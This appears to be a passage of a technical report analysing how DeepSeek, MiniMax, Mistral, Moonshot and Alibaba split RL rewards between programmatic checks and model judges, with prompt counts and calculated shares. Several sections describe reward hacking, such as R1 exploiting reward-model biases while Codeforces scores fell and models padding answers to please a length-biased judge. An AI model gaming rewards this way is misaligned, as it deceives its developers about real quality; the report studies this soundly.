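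A judge model was also used in the second fine-tuning stage, which is not RL. DeepSeek sampled several answers per reasoning prompt from the checkpoint produced by the first RL stage and kept only the correct ones. Programs could check the answers to prompts already used in that stage. For some of the added prompts, DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model, compared each answer with a reference answer and labelled it correct or incorrect. These labels determined which examples R1 was trained to imitate, much as GPT-4o's ratings determined Tülu 3's preferred answers, except that DeepSeek-V3 had a reference answer.

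### Reward hacking

DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps because it thought longer training on the preference reward might lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to produce answers that score well without being better. The company had seen this with the helpfulness model. A training curve in the Nature supplement shows the reward continuing to rise while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. DeepSeek attributes this to R1 learning to satisfy systematic biases in the reward model instead of real human preferences.

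The curve is good evidence that the reward had stopped tracking reasoning ability, but weaker evidence about the cause. A model can also lose programming skill because general tasks replace programming tasks in the batch, and the supplement's short account includes no matching run with general tasks but without the helpfulness reward. A falling Codeforces score also does not show that the answers to general prompts got worse, which is what reward hacking would mean for the tasks the helpfulness model was scoring. Controlled experiments on how models exploit judges, which a later section covers, separate these effects better.

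DeepSeek gave a similar reason for rejecting process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. The team wrote that using one "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the pipeline. The same worry led DeepSeek to score reasoning with rules and to limit preference training to a short final phase.

Even a short phase of judged training can change a model noticeably. R1 scored 63.7% on the Chinese version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek says R1 scored lower mainly because it refused certain questions after safety RL, and that it could have scored over 70% without safety RL. The harmlessness reward may therefore have lowered R1's score by more than six percentage points, although it was used in less than a quarter of one stage's steps.

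### What changed with peer review

The January 2025 preprint explained which kinds of task had which kind of reward, but its readers could not have calculated a share.

| Detail | Preprint, January 2025 | Nature version, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RL prompts by domain | No counts | 146,000 in five domains |
| Second RL stage | Rules for reasoning, reward models for general data | The same, with 1,700 steps and preference rewards only in the last 400 |
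| Reward models | Follow the DeepSeek-V3 pipeline | Two models, with some training settings |
| Fine-tuning examples | About 600,000 reasoning and 200,000 other | 804,745, by domain |
| Hacking of the helpfulness reward | Not reported | Training curve |

DeepSeek added the table of RL data after January 2025 and published it with the Nature paper on September 17. The revised preprint has the same table and numbers. The step counts show that reward models did not take part from the first step of the second stage. The first version left this unclear because it described that stage as one mixture of reasoning and general data. It also described the amount of RL data for software engineering as "very limited" without giving a number, while the later version lists 8,000 bug-fixing problems.

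DeepSeek probably added the new table because of peer review. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company clarified technical details in response to the reviewers, including the kinds of data it had trained the model on. One reviewer, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand". Few other developers have submitted a model to peer review, and Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who also reviewed the paper, said DeepSeek had set "a very welcome precedent".

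### DeepSeek-V3.2

With *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek dropped the late, separate phase for preferences. It first trained specialist models by RL in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, and used their outputs to train a single model. That model then went through thousands of RL steps in one stage that combined reasoning, agent and general tasks, whereas R1 had trained on general tasks for 400 steps. DeepSeek says that mixing the tasks balances performance across domains and avoids the forgetting that can occur when one stage follows another.

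For general tasks, V3.2 also replaces R1's two reward models with a generative reward model and a separate rubric for each prompt. Reasoning and agent tasks get a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. A rubric might be harder to exploit than a general sense of helpfulness, which would explain why DeepSeek was willing to use judged rewards for longer, but the company doesn't give this as its reason.

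The published task counts cover only agent training.

| Agent tasks | Number | Share (calculated) | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | 59.0% | Rules for some tasks, generative reward model for others |
| Software engineering | 24,667 | 28.9% | Rules, using the software's tests |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 6.9% | Rules |
| General agent | 4,417 | 5.2% | Verification functions in Python |
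| Total | 85,267 | 100% | |

Search is the largest group and the only one scored by both checks and models. The report mostly describes factual questions written by AI agents. One agent picked an obscure subject, explored it with search tools and wrote questions with answers. Several others then attempted each question, and a checking agent kept it only if the reference answer was right and all the attempts were wrong. DeepSeek also added prompts from its existing helpfulness data where a search tool was useful, and a generative reward model scored responses against rubrics.

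The report doesn't give the number of search tasks that came from the helpfulness data. It is also unclear whether the generative reward model scored only those tasks or the factual questions too. The model-judged share of the counted agent tasks could therefore be anywhere from just above 0% to 59% (calculated). The table describes all the search prompts as synthesized, so the count may leave out the prompts from older datasets, which makes even the lower end uncertain.

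The DeepSeek-V3.2 report gives no counts for reasoning or general prompts, so the overall share judged by models cannot be calculated. If DeepSeek had added the 85,267 agent tasks to the 146,000 prompts in R1's table, models would judge between 28.5% and 50.3% of the total (calculated), depending on whether they judge the search tasks. The real pool was probably different, and the batch weights, which would matter more, are unknown.

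In the other three groups, programs set the rewards, but models did much of the work of building the checks. For the general agent tasks, an AI agent created 1,827 small environments, each with a database and tools, and wrote the tasks, solutions and verification functions. One task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated hotels or restaurants and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. A short program can check a plan, though finding a valid one takes a long search. DeepSeek then kept only tasks that its model had solved at least once in 100 attempts. For software engineering, it took reported bugs and their fixes from GitHub and had an agent set up the code. A task counted as usable only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had already passed.

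### How much each judged attempt counts

Even a batch share would not fully measure the influence of the two kinds of reward on V3.2, because DeepSeek changed the formula for the advantage. R1's version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, while the one in *DeepSeek-V3.2* only subtracts the mean:

A_i = R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)

Under this rule, the spread of the rewards affects how strongly a task changes the model. If 4 of 16 attempts solve a mathematics problem, with rewards of 1 and 0, the correct attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If a judge gives half the attempts at a writing task 0.6 and the other half 0.8, their advantages are only −0.1 and 0.1. The standard deviation of the advantages is about four times as large for the mathematics problem (calculated). With R1's formula, it would be the same for both.

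The scores in this example are invented because the report doesn't give the scale of V3.2's generative reward model. A judge that scored from 0 to 10 could reverse the effect. DeepSeek also found that different domains benefit from different strengths of the penalty that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself, and that mathematics can do well with a weak penalty or none. So RL can change the model by different amounts in two domains with equal batch shares.

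DeepSeek trained an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning data, but not all of its rewards came from rule-based checks. The training included the proof problems and reward method of the earlier DeepSeekMath-V2, which uses a trained model to grade proofs. R1's developers had left proofs out because they lacked a reliable way to check them. Speciale scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

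### DeepSeek's 2026 models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the single mixed stage with on-policy distillation from several experts. DeepSeek fine-tunes a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, and then trains it by RL with GRPO. A single student model then learns from all the experts. The student writes its own attempts, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the expert, with a heavy penalty for tokens to which the expert assigns low probability.

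This makes a single share harder to define. Checks and judges set the rewards for the experts, but the final model learns from the experts' probabilities. A share for V4 would have to combine the mix of graders in each expert's RL with that expert's weight in the distillation. If distillation counted as model-judged reward, a neural network would score everything in the last stage, including mathematics the expert had learned entirely from programmatic rewards.

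According to the paper's introduction, "reward models tailored to specific success criteria" guide the experts' RL. DeepSeek uses the term "reward model" loosely, so these graders weren't necessarily neural networks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes GRPO as using a set of reward models to score every output, although its reasoning rewards come from rules, and the Nature supplement refers to a "rule-based reward model". The introduction therefore doesn't give enough information to calculate the split between checks and judges.

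In September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model with better benchmark results than the larger V4-Pro. DeepSeek credited new pretraining methods and "larger-scale RL post-training" for these results. The added RL could have been scored by checks, models or both, so the announcement doesn't show whether the model-judged share rose or fell.

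## MiniMax-M1 and Magistral

In June 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax and the French company Mistral each published a report on a reasoning model and gave counts of its RL tasks. Models judged the responses to 15–16% of the prompts for MiniMax-M1 (calculated). The share for Magistral is zero, because Mistral used only mathematics and code problems that a program can check. Later reports from both companies describe a wider range of graders but give fewer numbers.

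### The RL tasks of MiniMax-M1

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes an open-weight model with 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active for each token. The report sorts its RL tasks by how they are graded, into those that rules can verify and general tasks that need a model's feedback.

| Domain | Samples | Share (calculated) | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | nearly 50,000 | 30–31% | Program compares the final answer with a reference |
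| Logic | about 53,000 | 32–33% | A separate program for each of 41 task types |
| Competitive programming | 30,000 | 18–19% | Test cases |
| Software engineering | "several thousand" | 1–5% | Test cases run in a sandbox |
| General | 25,000 | 15–16% | Generative reward model |
| Total | about 160,000–167,000 | 100% | |

In these ranges, "several thousand" means 2,000 to 9,000. The exact number has little effect on the model-judged share, which would be 15.8% even with no software-engineering samples.

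MiniMax filtered heavily to keep the first four domains checkable. For mathematics, it started with hundreds of thousands of competition problems, removed proofs, problems with several parts and true-or-false questions, which a model can guess, and rewrote multiple-choice questions to require a written answer. It then kept only problems that a strong reasoning model solved sometimes, but less than 90% of the time. Programs generated the logic problems, which include ciphers and Sudoku. MiniMax-Text-01, the model from which M1 was developed, wrote tests for programming problems that lacked them. As with Olmo 3's code data, these prompts count as verifiable although a model helped build the check.

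MiniMax-M1's model-judged share is far below the 43–49% calculated for DeepSeek-R1, mainly because MiniMax used 25,000 general prompts and DeepSeek used 66,000. The gap would be wider if both companies had scored science questions the same way. A program scores DeepSeek's multiple-choice science questions, while MiniMax put science questions with hard-to-match answers in its general set and had a model judge them.

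### How the generative reward model scores an answer

Some of the 25,000 general samples have a correct answer that can be written in many ways, as is common in science. For these, the generative reward model grades how well the response agrees with the correct answer on a five-point scale. MiniMax tested the reward model on a human-labeled benchmark that focused on cases where rule-based checkers had failed. The team also used it to pick the best of N responses to each question, and compared the accuracy of its picks with the highest accuracy possible, which is the proportion of questions with at least one correct response among the N.

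Creative writing, instruction following and similar tasks have no single correct answer, so MiniMax gave each prompt a model-written response to compare against. Several internal and external models wrote candidates, and a Swiss-system tournament of pairwise comparisons selected one. During RL, the judge compares each attempt with this response and returns −1 if the attempt is worse, 0 if the two are similar and 1 if it is better. Where the prompt sets explicit constraints, a program also tests whether the attempt meets them, which makes the reward a hybrid. These prompts belong in the model-judged share.

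*MiniMax-M1* doesn't state how many of the 25,000 samples are in each group, so samples judged against a known correct answer could make up anywhere from almost none to almost all of the 15–16%.

M1's advantage formula, like R1's, divides by the standard deviation, so the wider scale of the pairwise score does not by itself give general tasks more influence. But ties are more likely with a three-valued score than with a fine-grained one. Once the model regularly beats the comparison response, whole groups of attempts will score 1, and the model will learn nothing from them.

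### The judge's preference for long answers

MiniMax found that its generative reward models preferred longer responses over concise ones that may have been better, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. A model trained against such a reward model can raise its reward by padding its answers. The risk is greater for reasoning models because RL on mathematics and code already tends to lengthen their answers, so a monitor can't treat every increase in length as a fault.

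Before RL began, the team tried to fix the judge by training it on responses of more varied length and quality, adding adversarial examples and changing its architecture. These measures often failed once RL started. MiniMax then monitored the run for responses that grew longer and earned more reward without solving more tasks or reasoning in more depth. When this happened, the team immediately recalibrated the judge. It also clipped and normalised the rewards to reduce the effect of extreme scores.

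The report doesn't give the number of recalibrations or compare the run with one that lacked them, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The account still illustrates the limits of testing a judge in advance, because training exposed a weakness that remained after all the offline fixes. DeepSeek handled a similar problem by confining preference rewards to R1's last 400 steps, whereas MiniMax used its judge for longer, or at least planned to, and repaired it during training.

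### Why the prompt share is not a training share

M1's RL began with only the rule-checked tasks. MiniMax then gradually mixed in the general ones and adjusted the weights of the two groups as training went on, so that the model would keep its skill in mathematics and code while it learned to handle open-ended requests. For a run of T equal steps, the model-judged batch share is therefore an average over time:

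s_j = (1/T) Σ_t w_t

Here w_t is the fraction of tasks at step t that come from the general set. The report gives neither these weights nor the step at which general tasks first appeared. If general tasks entered halfway through the run and rose steadily from zero to 30% of each batch by the end, they would make up 7.5% of all tasks drawn. If they entered after a tenth of the run and rose steadily to 60%, they would make up 27%. Both schedules are invented, but both fit MiniMax's description and use the same pool of prompts. DeepSeek did publish the step at which preference rewards began for R1.

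MiniMax also changed the pool when it trained M1 further to extend its maximum answer length from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. It removed problems that the 40,000-token version solved easily, shifted the distribution towards hard mathematics and code, and cut back on synthetic reasoning data, which had made the model's long outputs repetitive. Removing all 53,000 logic samples and nothing else would have raised the model-judged share of prompts to 22–23% (calculated). Giving more weight to mathematics and code would then have lowered the model-judged share of each batch.

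MiniMax reports that the full RL run took three weeks on 512 GPUs, or about 258,000 GPU-hours (calculated), at a rental cost of $534,700. It gives no separate cost for running the judge, so the cost figure can't be used to work out how much of the scoring was done by checks and how much by models either.

### Magistral's filters

*Magistral* (2025) avoids most of these difficulties by not using model judges. Mistral trained Magistral Medium by RL on problems whose answers are numbers or mathematical expressions, and on programming problems with tests.

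| Mathematics set | Problems | Kept from the previous stage (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 699,000 | |
| After the format filter | 501,000 | 71.7% |
| After the difficulty filter | 38,000 | 7.6% |

The format filter removed incomplete problems, proofs and problems with several parts. Like MiniMax, Mistral rewrote multiple-choice questions instead of checking the chosen letter.

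Mistral filtered the problems by difficulty in two passes. Mistral Large 2, an older model, first tried every problem 16 times, and the team dropped those it never solved or solved too often. Mistral then trained a 24-billion-parameter model by RL on the remaining problems, solely to measure difficulty better. This stronger model tried every problem in the original collection 16 times. With only the first pass, many hard but valid problems would have looked unsolvable. After the second pass, the team also removed problems where most of the model's attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the reference, because it assumed the reference was probably wrong.

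For code, Mistral gives only the final count of 35,000 problems. The team ran known solutions against every test and discarded tests on which the solutions disagreed too much. If the solutions agreed with each other but not with the expected output, the team corrected the test. It also duplicated problem statements where possible, to ask for one solution in Python and one in C++. The 35,000 may therefore contain as few as 17,500 distinct problems, and mathematics makes up between 52% and 68% of all distinct problems, depending on how many of the code problems are copies (calculated).

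The initial count of 699,000, taken before filtering, is about eighteen times the size of Magistral's final mathematics training set (calculated). Comparing an unfiltered count in one domain with a filtered count in another would distort the shares just as badly.

### Magistral's reward

Four components make up the reward for each attempt.

| Component | Effect on the reward | How it is set |
|---|---|---|
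| Format | 0.1 if correct; otherwise the total is 0 and grading stops | Rules for marking the reasoning and the final answer |
| Correctness | 0.9 if correct | Answer match for mathematics; 20 randomly chosen tests for code, all of which must pass |
| Length | between 0 and −0.1 | Number of tokens |
| Language | 0.1 if problem, reasoning and answer are in one language | A small trained text classifier |

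A correct answer in the right language earns 1.1 if it stays clear of the length limit. A wrong one with the right format and language earns 0.2 (calculated). The length penalty grows in a straight line as an answer of |y| tokens nears the maximum l_max:

R_length = −0.1 · (|y| − l_max + l_cache) / l_cache

The constant l_cache is the width of the zone where the penalty applies. The penalty is zero below that zone and stays at −0.1 beyond l_max.

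Mistral added the language bonus because early runs mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one answer. To train for this, the team translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. The classifier is a trained model, so under a very strict definition, every well-formatted attempt would count as model-judged. But it only identifies a language, and its bonus is at most 0.1, compared with 0.9 for correctness, so it makes more sense to count 100% of Magistral's prompts as scored by checks.

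Mistral also tried rewarding code in proportion to the tests it passed. In a 250-step experiment, this discarded only a third as much data as all-or-nothing scoring, because fewer groups of attempts all received the same score. But the resulting model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The team suggests that partial credit can reward wrong solutions.

Mistral also changed its data during the run, adding harder problems, removing solved ones and cutting the batch from about 8,000 attempts to 4,000 and then 2,000. The split between mathematics and code in the batches is therefore unknown. The model-judged share is still zero at every step, whichever unit is used to measure it.

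Training on checkable tasks alone did not make Magistral Medium worse at following instructions or calling functions. Its score went from 86.8 to 87.4 on Mistral's version of IFEval, and from 87.2 to 87.4 on an internal function-calling test. Neither test measures the tone or helpfulness of a chat reply, though. Magistral Medium started from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, a finished assistant, so the figure of zero covers only the RL that Mistral added to it.

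### MiniMax's later reports

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) covers three successive models, M2, M2.5 and M2.7. It describes in much more detail how MiniMax builds its tasks, but doesn't give the number of RL prompts in any domain. Every training stage mixes reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks. The early stages put more weight on reasoning and general tasks, and the later ones on agent and coding tasks, but the report doesn't give the ratios. This emphasis on general tasks early in training reverses M1's order. MiniMax says it mixed all four from the start because training on one domain after another eroded earlier gains.

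A task's domain is also a weaker guide to its grader than it was for M1. Within coding, tests score bug fixes, and a second language model checks code reviews, which MiniMax calls only approximately verifiable. For whole applications, an agent launches the program, clicks through it and judges its functions and appearance against expert-written criteria. MiniMax used this agent to select examples for fine-tuning and describes it as a basis for later RL. For spreadsheets, MiniMax prefers to compare recalculated cell values with a correct workbook but uses a rubric or an agent where several layouts would be acceptable. Role-play has a preference reward based on feedback from users of MiniMax's products.

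The M2 models' reward formula adds a further complication:

r_t = α · r_process + β · r_speed + r_perf

The last term measures success at the task. The speed term rewards finishing in less time than a reference run. The process term penalises mixed languages and badly formed tool calls, which a program can detect. It also rewards "well-structured intermediate reasoning steps", but the report doesn't state whether a program or a model recognises those. If a model does, the reward is partly model-judged even for a bug fix with a full set of tests. MiniMax doesn't publish the values of α or β.

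The figures in MiniMax's announcements show the scale of its RL, but not whether tests or judges supplied the rewards. MiniMax says it trained M2.5 in "hundreds of thousands" of real-world environments. In a post about its RL software, Forge, it counts over a hundred thousand "agent scaffolds and environments", where a scaffold is the program that connects a model to its tools. The second figure therefore mixes tasks with the software used to attempt them. For M4, released in December 2026, MiniMax used the equivalent of 20% of the pretraining compute on RL and trained specialist models in 28 domains before merging them. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) adds that the system ran at the scale of 10,000 accelerators.

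### Ministral 3

Mistral added judge models to its RL with the small models of *Ministral 3* (2026), which have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The reasoning versions first go through RL on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, using data filtered by Magistral's method. A second RL stage covers chat, instruction following and open-ended reasoning. For each prompt, Mistral generates a rubric of small, separate criteria, and a judge model decides which criteria an attempt meets. The reward is the fraction met, so an attempt that meets four of five criteria earns 0.8.

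The report gives neither prompt counts nor step counts for the two stages, so Mistral's model-judged share has risen from zero to an unknown amount. Magistral's 38,000 and 35,000 problems can't be used as the prompt count for the first stage, because that stage added visual tasks and drew on a new collection of sources.

After RL, the reasoning models go through online direct preference optimization. The model writes two answers to a prompt, a reward model estimates which one people would prefer, and training shifts the model towards that answer. The reward model is given only the final answers, without the reasoning. Unlike the preference tuning of Tülu 3, this method trains the model on answers it has just written, so it meets this report's definition of RL, although it isn't called RL.

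The only RL in the Instruct versions of Ministral 3 is online preference tuning, if that counts as RL. If it doesn't, these versions have no RL rewards to divide. If it does, the reward model evaluates the answers to practically all of their training prompts, except when an answer falls into an endless loop and a simple rule marks that answer as the loser.

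## Partial counts in the Kimi, Qwen3 and GLM reports

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, and Alibaba's Qwen team give exact figures for part of their training and describe the rest without numbers. Moonshot reports how many examples it used to train a grader, and Alibaba reports how many prompts it used in one of two RL stages. Readers can't calculate the overall share judged by models from these figures, the way they can from DeepSeek-R1's full table of prompts. The Kimi reports also show that a model can grade a mathematics problem even when the answer is known.

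### The mathematics grader of Kimi k1.5

*Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained each of two reward models for mathematics on about 800,000 examples. This is the largest figure in the paper's RL section, but it is not the number of RL tasks. Both models take a problem, its reference answer and a response, and predict whether the response is correct. One outputs a score directly, and the other writes out its reasoning first. In spot checks, the first was right 84.4% of the time and the second 98.5%. Moonshot used the second in RL.

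That gap matters a great deal when training compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem are correct, so the model should learn nothing from it. If the grader's errors are independent and equally common on right and wrong answers, the less accurate grader rejects at least one of the 16 in about 93% of such cases, and the more accurate one in about 21% (calculated). Each wrong rejection pushes the model away from a correct answer.

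In k1.5, a model grades mathematics answers against a reference, so the rewards are model-judged even though every problem has a known answer. Most of the developers covered so far use a program instead. If they had used a model as Moonshot did, without changing their prompts, their model-judged shares would be much higher.

| Model | Model-judged prompts, as trained | If a model had graded all mathematics (calculated) |
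|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 0% | 50.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think | 20.4% | 49.2% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 15–16% | 45–47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% | 63.0% |

The order of the models would also change, with Tülu 3 moving from the lowest share to slightly above Olmo 3 Think's. Comparisons between developers therefore need to separate judges that are given the correct answer from judges that aren't. Otherwise, a change of mathematics grader will look like a move towards subjective rewards.

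For k1.5, Moonshot reports that it kept 323 code problems from a sample of 1,000. This gives the filter's pass rate, about a third, but not the number of code problems the model trained on. The description of the RL data gives no total for mathematics or for all domains together, so although the mathematics grader is known, the share of RL problems it scored is not.

The 800,000 examples are training data for the grader, and using them as a count of the problems that k1.5 attempted would be a serious error. They are more than five times as numerous as all the RL prompts in DeepSeek-R1's table (calculated). The same mathematics problem could appear in many examples with different responses, so the number of examples need not be related to the number of problems.

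### "Verifiable" tasks in Kimi K2

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger model, with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot divides its RL tasks into a "Verifiable Rewards Gym" and a group of open-ended tasks for which K2 judges its own answers. Models also grade some of the tasks in the gym, so this division doesn't fully separate the training scored by checks from the training scored by models.

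| Tasks in the gym | Grader |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and logic | Not specified; the mathematics and science tasks are question–answer pairs |
| Complex instructions | Code for constraints such as length, a judge model for those that need interpretation |
| Faithfulness to the supplied context | A judge model trained to find unsupported claims |
| Programming and software engineering | Tests |
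| Safety | A judge model with a rubric for each task, which returns success or failure |

Two of the five rows depend entirely on a model, and another depends partly on one. The instruction-following tasks have an extra check for responses that falsely claim to have met a constraint, but the report doesn't state whether a program or a model performs it.

Either programs or models could have scored the mathematics, science and logic tasks. K2's RL builds on that of k1.5, so a model may again have compared the answers with the references. In that case, programs alone would set the reward only for code and for instructions whose constraints can all be tested by running code. But a program could also check most of the logic puzzles, which include Sudoku and the 24 game. Moonshot gives no prompt count for any row, so even within the gym, the share of tasks judged by a model could be small or very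 large.

### How K2 judges its own answers

For creative writing and open-ended questions, which have no answer key, Moonshot developed what it calls a self-critique rubric reward. K2 writes several responses to a prompt, then compares them in pairs and ranks them.

The critic uses written rubrics. Some describe the assistant's basic values, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Unless Moonshot makes a rubric mandatory, the critic may weigh it against its own judgment, so the method falls somewhere between a rubric judge and a preference reward model.

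During supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot trained K2 to act as a critic, using a mix of public and in-house preference data. It continued training the critic during RL, on attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards. For example, if K2 writes two solutions to a programming problem and only one passes the tests, the critic's preference between them can be marked right or wrong. Moonshot reasons that this training also improves the critic's judgment of essays and conversations.

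What the critic learns from checkable tasks could easily carry over only weakly to tasks without checks. Knowing which of two programs runs correctly helps somewhat in judging a factual explanation, but much less in judging a short story. The critic and the writer are also the same model, so both may favor the same phrases or structures, which no programming test will correct. Moonshot credits the method with improvements in creative writing, complex reasoning and understanding what users want, but describes no comparison run in which the critic stayed fixed. K2's results are consistent with that claim but don't prove it. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, K2 had a win rate of 85.0%, the highest of the seven models Moonshot compared. On its hard prompts, K2 had 54.5%, behind Claude Opus 4 with 59.7%.

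K2's critic learns continuously during the run, so the same response could earn different rewards early and late in training. By contrast, Ai2 used an existing model as the judge for Olmo 3, and MiniMax recalibrated its judge when problems appeared.

Kimi K2's training also makes the two kinds of reward harder to separate. An attempt at a programming problem can train K2 both to write programs and to act as a critic, and the updated critic then scores open-ended tasks. A figure for the share of a batch scored by checks would count that attempt once, as checked, and leave out its effect on the critic's scores.

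Pairwise comparison can also take a lot of computation. With 16 responses to a prompt, comparing every pair takes 120 judgments, and finding the best one takes 15 (calculated). An answer-match check on one response takes a sixteenth of that work or less. Moonshot doesn't say how many responses it sampled per prompt or whether the critic compared every pair, so how much computation K2's grading took is unknown.

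### What else shaped K2 during RL

The formula that K2's training minimises is

L = E[ (1/K) Σ_i (r_i − r̄ − τ · log(π_θ(y_i) / π_old(y_i)))² ]

E is the average over prompts x. For each prompt, K is the number of attempts, r_i is the reward of attempt y_i, and r̄ is the mean reward. The ratio is the attempt's probability under the model being trained, π_θ, divided by its probability under the version that generated it, π_old. The constant τ limits how far training moves the model. Training reduces the squared term by pulling the logarithm of the ratio towards (r_i − r̄)/τ, so an attempt with an above-average reward becomes more likely.

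This formula, like the one in DeepSeek-V3.2, does not divide by the spread of the rewards. The influence of K2's self-critique therefore depends on how Moonshot turned the critic's ranking into numbers, which Moonshot does not explain in its description of the method.

Two additions to K2's RL training complicate the division into checks and judges. Moonshot set a maximum number of tokens for each type of task, and cut off and penalised responses that exceeded it, so a program can lower the reward even when the critic judges the content. Moonshot also added a loss term, PTX, that trains K2 to imitate hand-selected examples during RL so that it doesn't forget them. These examples have no grader, so working out how much of the whole stage came from rewards would require the weight of this term.

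Most of the numbers Moonshot gives for K2 describe parts of the training other than RL. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones. From these it built thousands of simulated agents, wrote tasks with rubrics, and had a judge model keep only the attempts that met the criteria. This produced tens of thousands of examples for supervised fine-tuning. The judge model in this step selected examples for imitation and didn't set RL rewards. The tools also can't be counted as RL environments, unlike the synthetic environments DeepSeek built for V3.2.

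Moonshot's other figure, which does concern RL, is that its code infrastructure could run over 10,000 sandboxes (isolated environments for executing programs) at once. This measures capacity, so the number of different tasks could have been a few thousand or several million.

### Kimi K2.5 and K3

With *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026), Moonshot extended joint training to text and images and added Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator model splits a complex task into parts and passes them to other agents that work in parallel. The RL for Agent Swarm used verifiable rewards and updated only the orchestrator.

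Such a system also complicates token counts, because training adjusts the probabilities of only the orchestrator's tokens. In an invented example, an orchestrator writes 5,000 tokens and starts ten agents that write 20,000 each, so the model learns from only 5,000 of the attempt's 205,000 tokens, or 2.4%. If swarm tasks are scored by checks and chat tasks by models, the checked share would be far larger when counting all tokens than when counting only those the model learned from.

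*Kimi K3* (July 2026) reports RL on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model across general, agentic and coding domains and at several levels of reasoning effort. According to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the report states that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes across training and evaluation. It also states that Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, then distilled them into a single model.

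The 10,000 figure for K2 counts sandboxes that could run at once, while the newer figure of 51.2 million is a running total, so comparing them can't show how much Moonshot's RL grew between the models. If 10,000 sandboxes had run around the clock for 30 days, with a new one for each ten-minute attempt, K2's total would have been 43.2 million (calculated).

The sandbox total also doesn't show how much of the training was scored by checks and how much by models. It covers evaluation as well as training, and one attempt may use several sandboxes or none. A model can judge a task that runs in a sandbox, as when MiniMax's agent opens an application and assesses its appearance. Counting teachers doesn't give the split either. Three of the nine cover the general domain, where judged rewards are most likely, but they may not supply a third of the distillation data. As with DeepSeek-V4, the final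 model learns from its teachers' outputs, so the teachers' reward mix affects it only indirectly.

K3's figures give a better idea of the scale of Moonshot's agent training than K2's did. They don't bring a reward share any closer.

### Qwen3's two RL stages

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has the reverse problem from k1.5, because its exact figure does count RL prompts but only in one stage. Alibaba released eight open-weight Qwen3 models in 2025, with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. The 32-billion and 235-billion-parameter versions went through four stages of post-training:

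1. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning examples
2. Reasoning RL, with 3,995 prompts
3. Fine-tuning that combines long reasoning and direct answers in one model
4. General RL, with over 20 kinds of task

For reasoning RL, the Qwen team collected 3,995 query-verifier pairs, less than 3% of the number of RL prompts in DeepSeek-R1's table (calculated). It chose queries that the model hadn't encountered in the first stage and could learn from, and that were as hard as possible while covering many subjects. Over 170 training steps on this small set, the 235-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1, equivalent to solving four or five more problems.

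The small number of prompts in Qwen3's reasoning RL is a poor measure of the amount of training, and it is an extreme case of how far prompt counts can differ from the number of attempts. The team found that a large batch and many attempts per query helped, but did not publish either number. A batch of 24 queries would have been enough to use nearly every query once in 170 steps. With 128 queries per step, each query would have come up about five times, and with 512, about 22 times (calculated).

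Programs probably graded the answers to most or all of the 3,995 queries. The team says rule-based rewards are widely used in this stage, and it had built the earlier fine-tuning data from problems with reference answers or test cases. But a "verifier" can also be a model, like Moonshot's mathematics grader, and "widely used" doesn't rule out using a model to grade answers that are hard to match.

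The general stage aimed to improve instruction following, formatting, helpful and engaging replies, tool use, and performance in special settings such as answering from retrieved documents. It used three types of reward.

| Reward in general RL | What sets it | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | A program | Instruction following, output format |
| Model-based with a reference | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted with a reference answer | Questions whose answers can take many forms |
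| Model-based without a reference | A reward model trained on human preferences, which returns one number | Open-ended requests |

The report gives no prompt count, step count or batch weight for this stage, and doesn't sort the 20-odd tasks by reward type. Even if it did, seven of 20 tasks using the preference reward model would amount to a 35% share only if all the tasks had equal weight. For tool use, real environments returned the results of the model's actions while it worked, but the report doesn't specify which grader then scored the attempt.

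The missing count could put the overall share almost anywhere. Suppose programs graded all 3,995 reasoning queries, and the general stage added J prompts scored by models and P scored by programs. The model-judged share of prompts is then

s = J / (3,995 + P + J)

| Judged prompts in general RL (J) | Checked prompts in general RL (P) | Model-judged share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 20.0% |
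| 1,000 | 10,000 | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 71.5% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 41.7% |

All the values of J and P are invented, but they are modest compared with other developers' figures. If Alibaba had used 66,000 judged general prompts, the number in DeepSeek-R1's table, and no extra checked ones, the judged share would be 94%. The counted stage is so small that the share could be almost anything.

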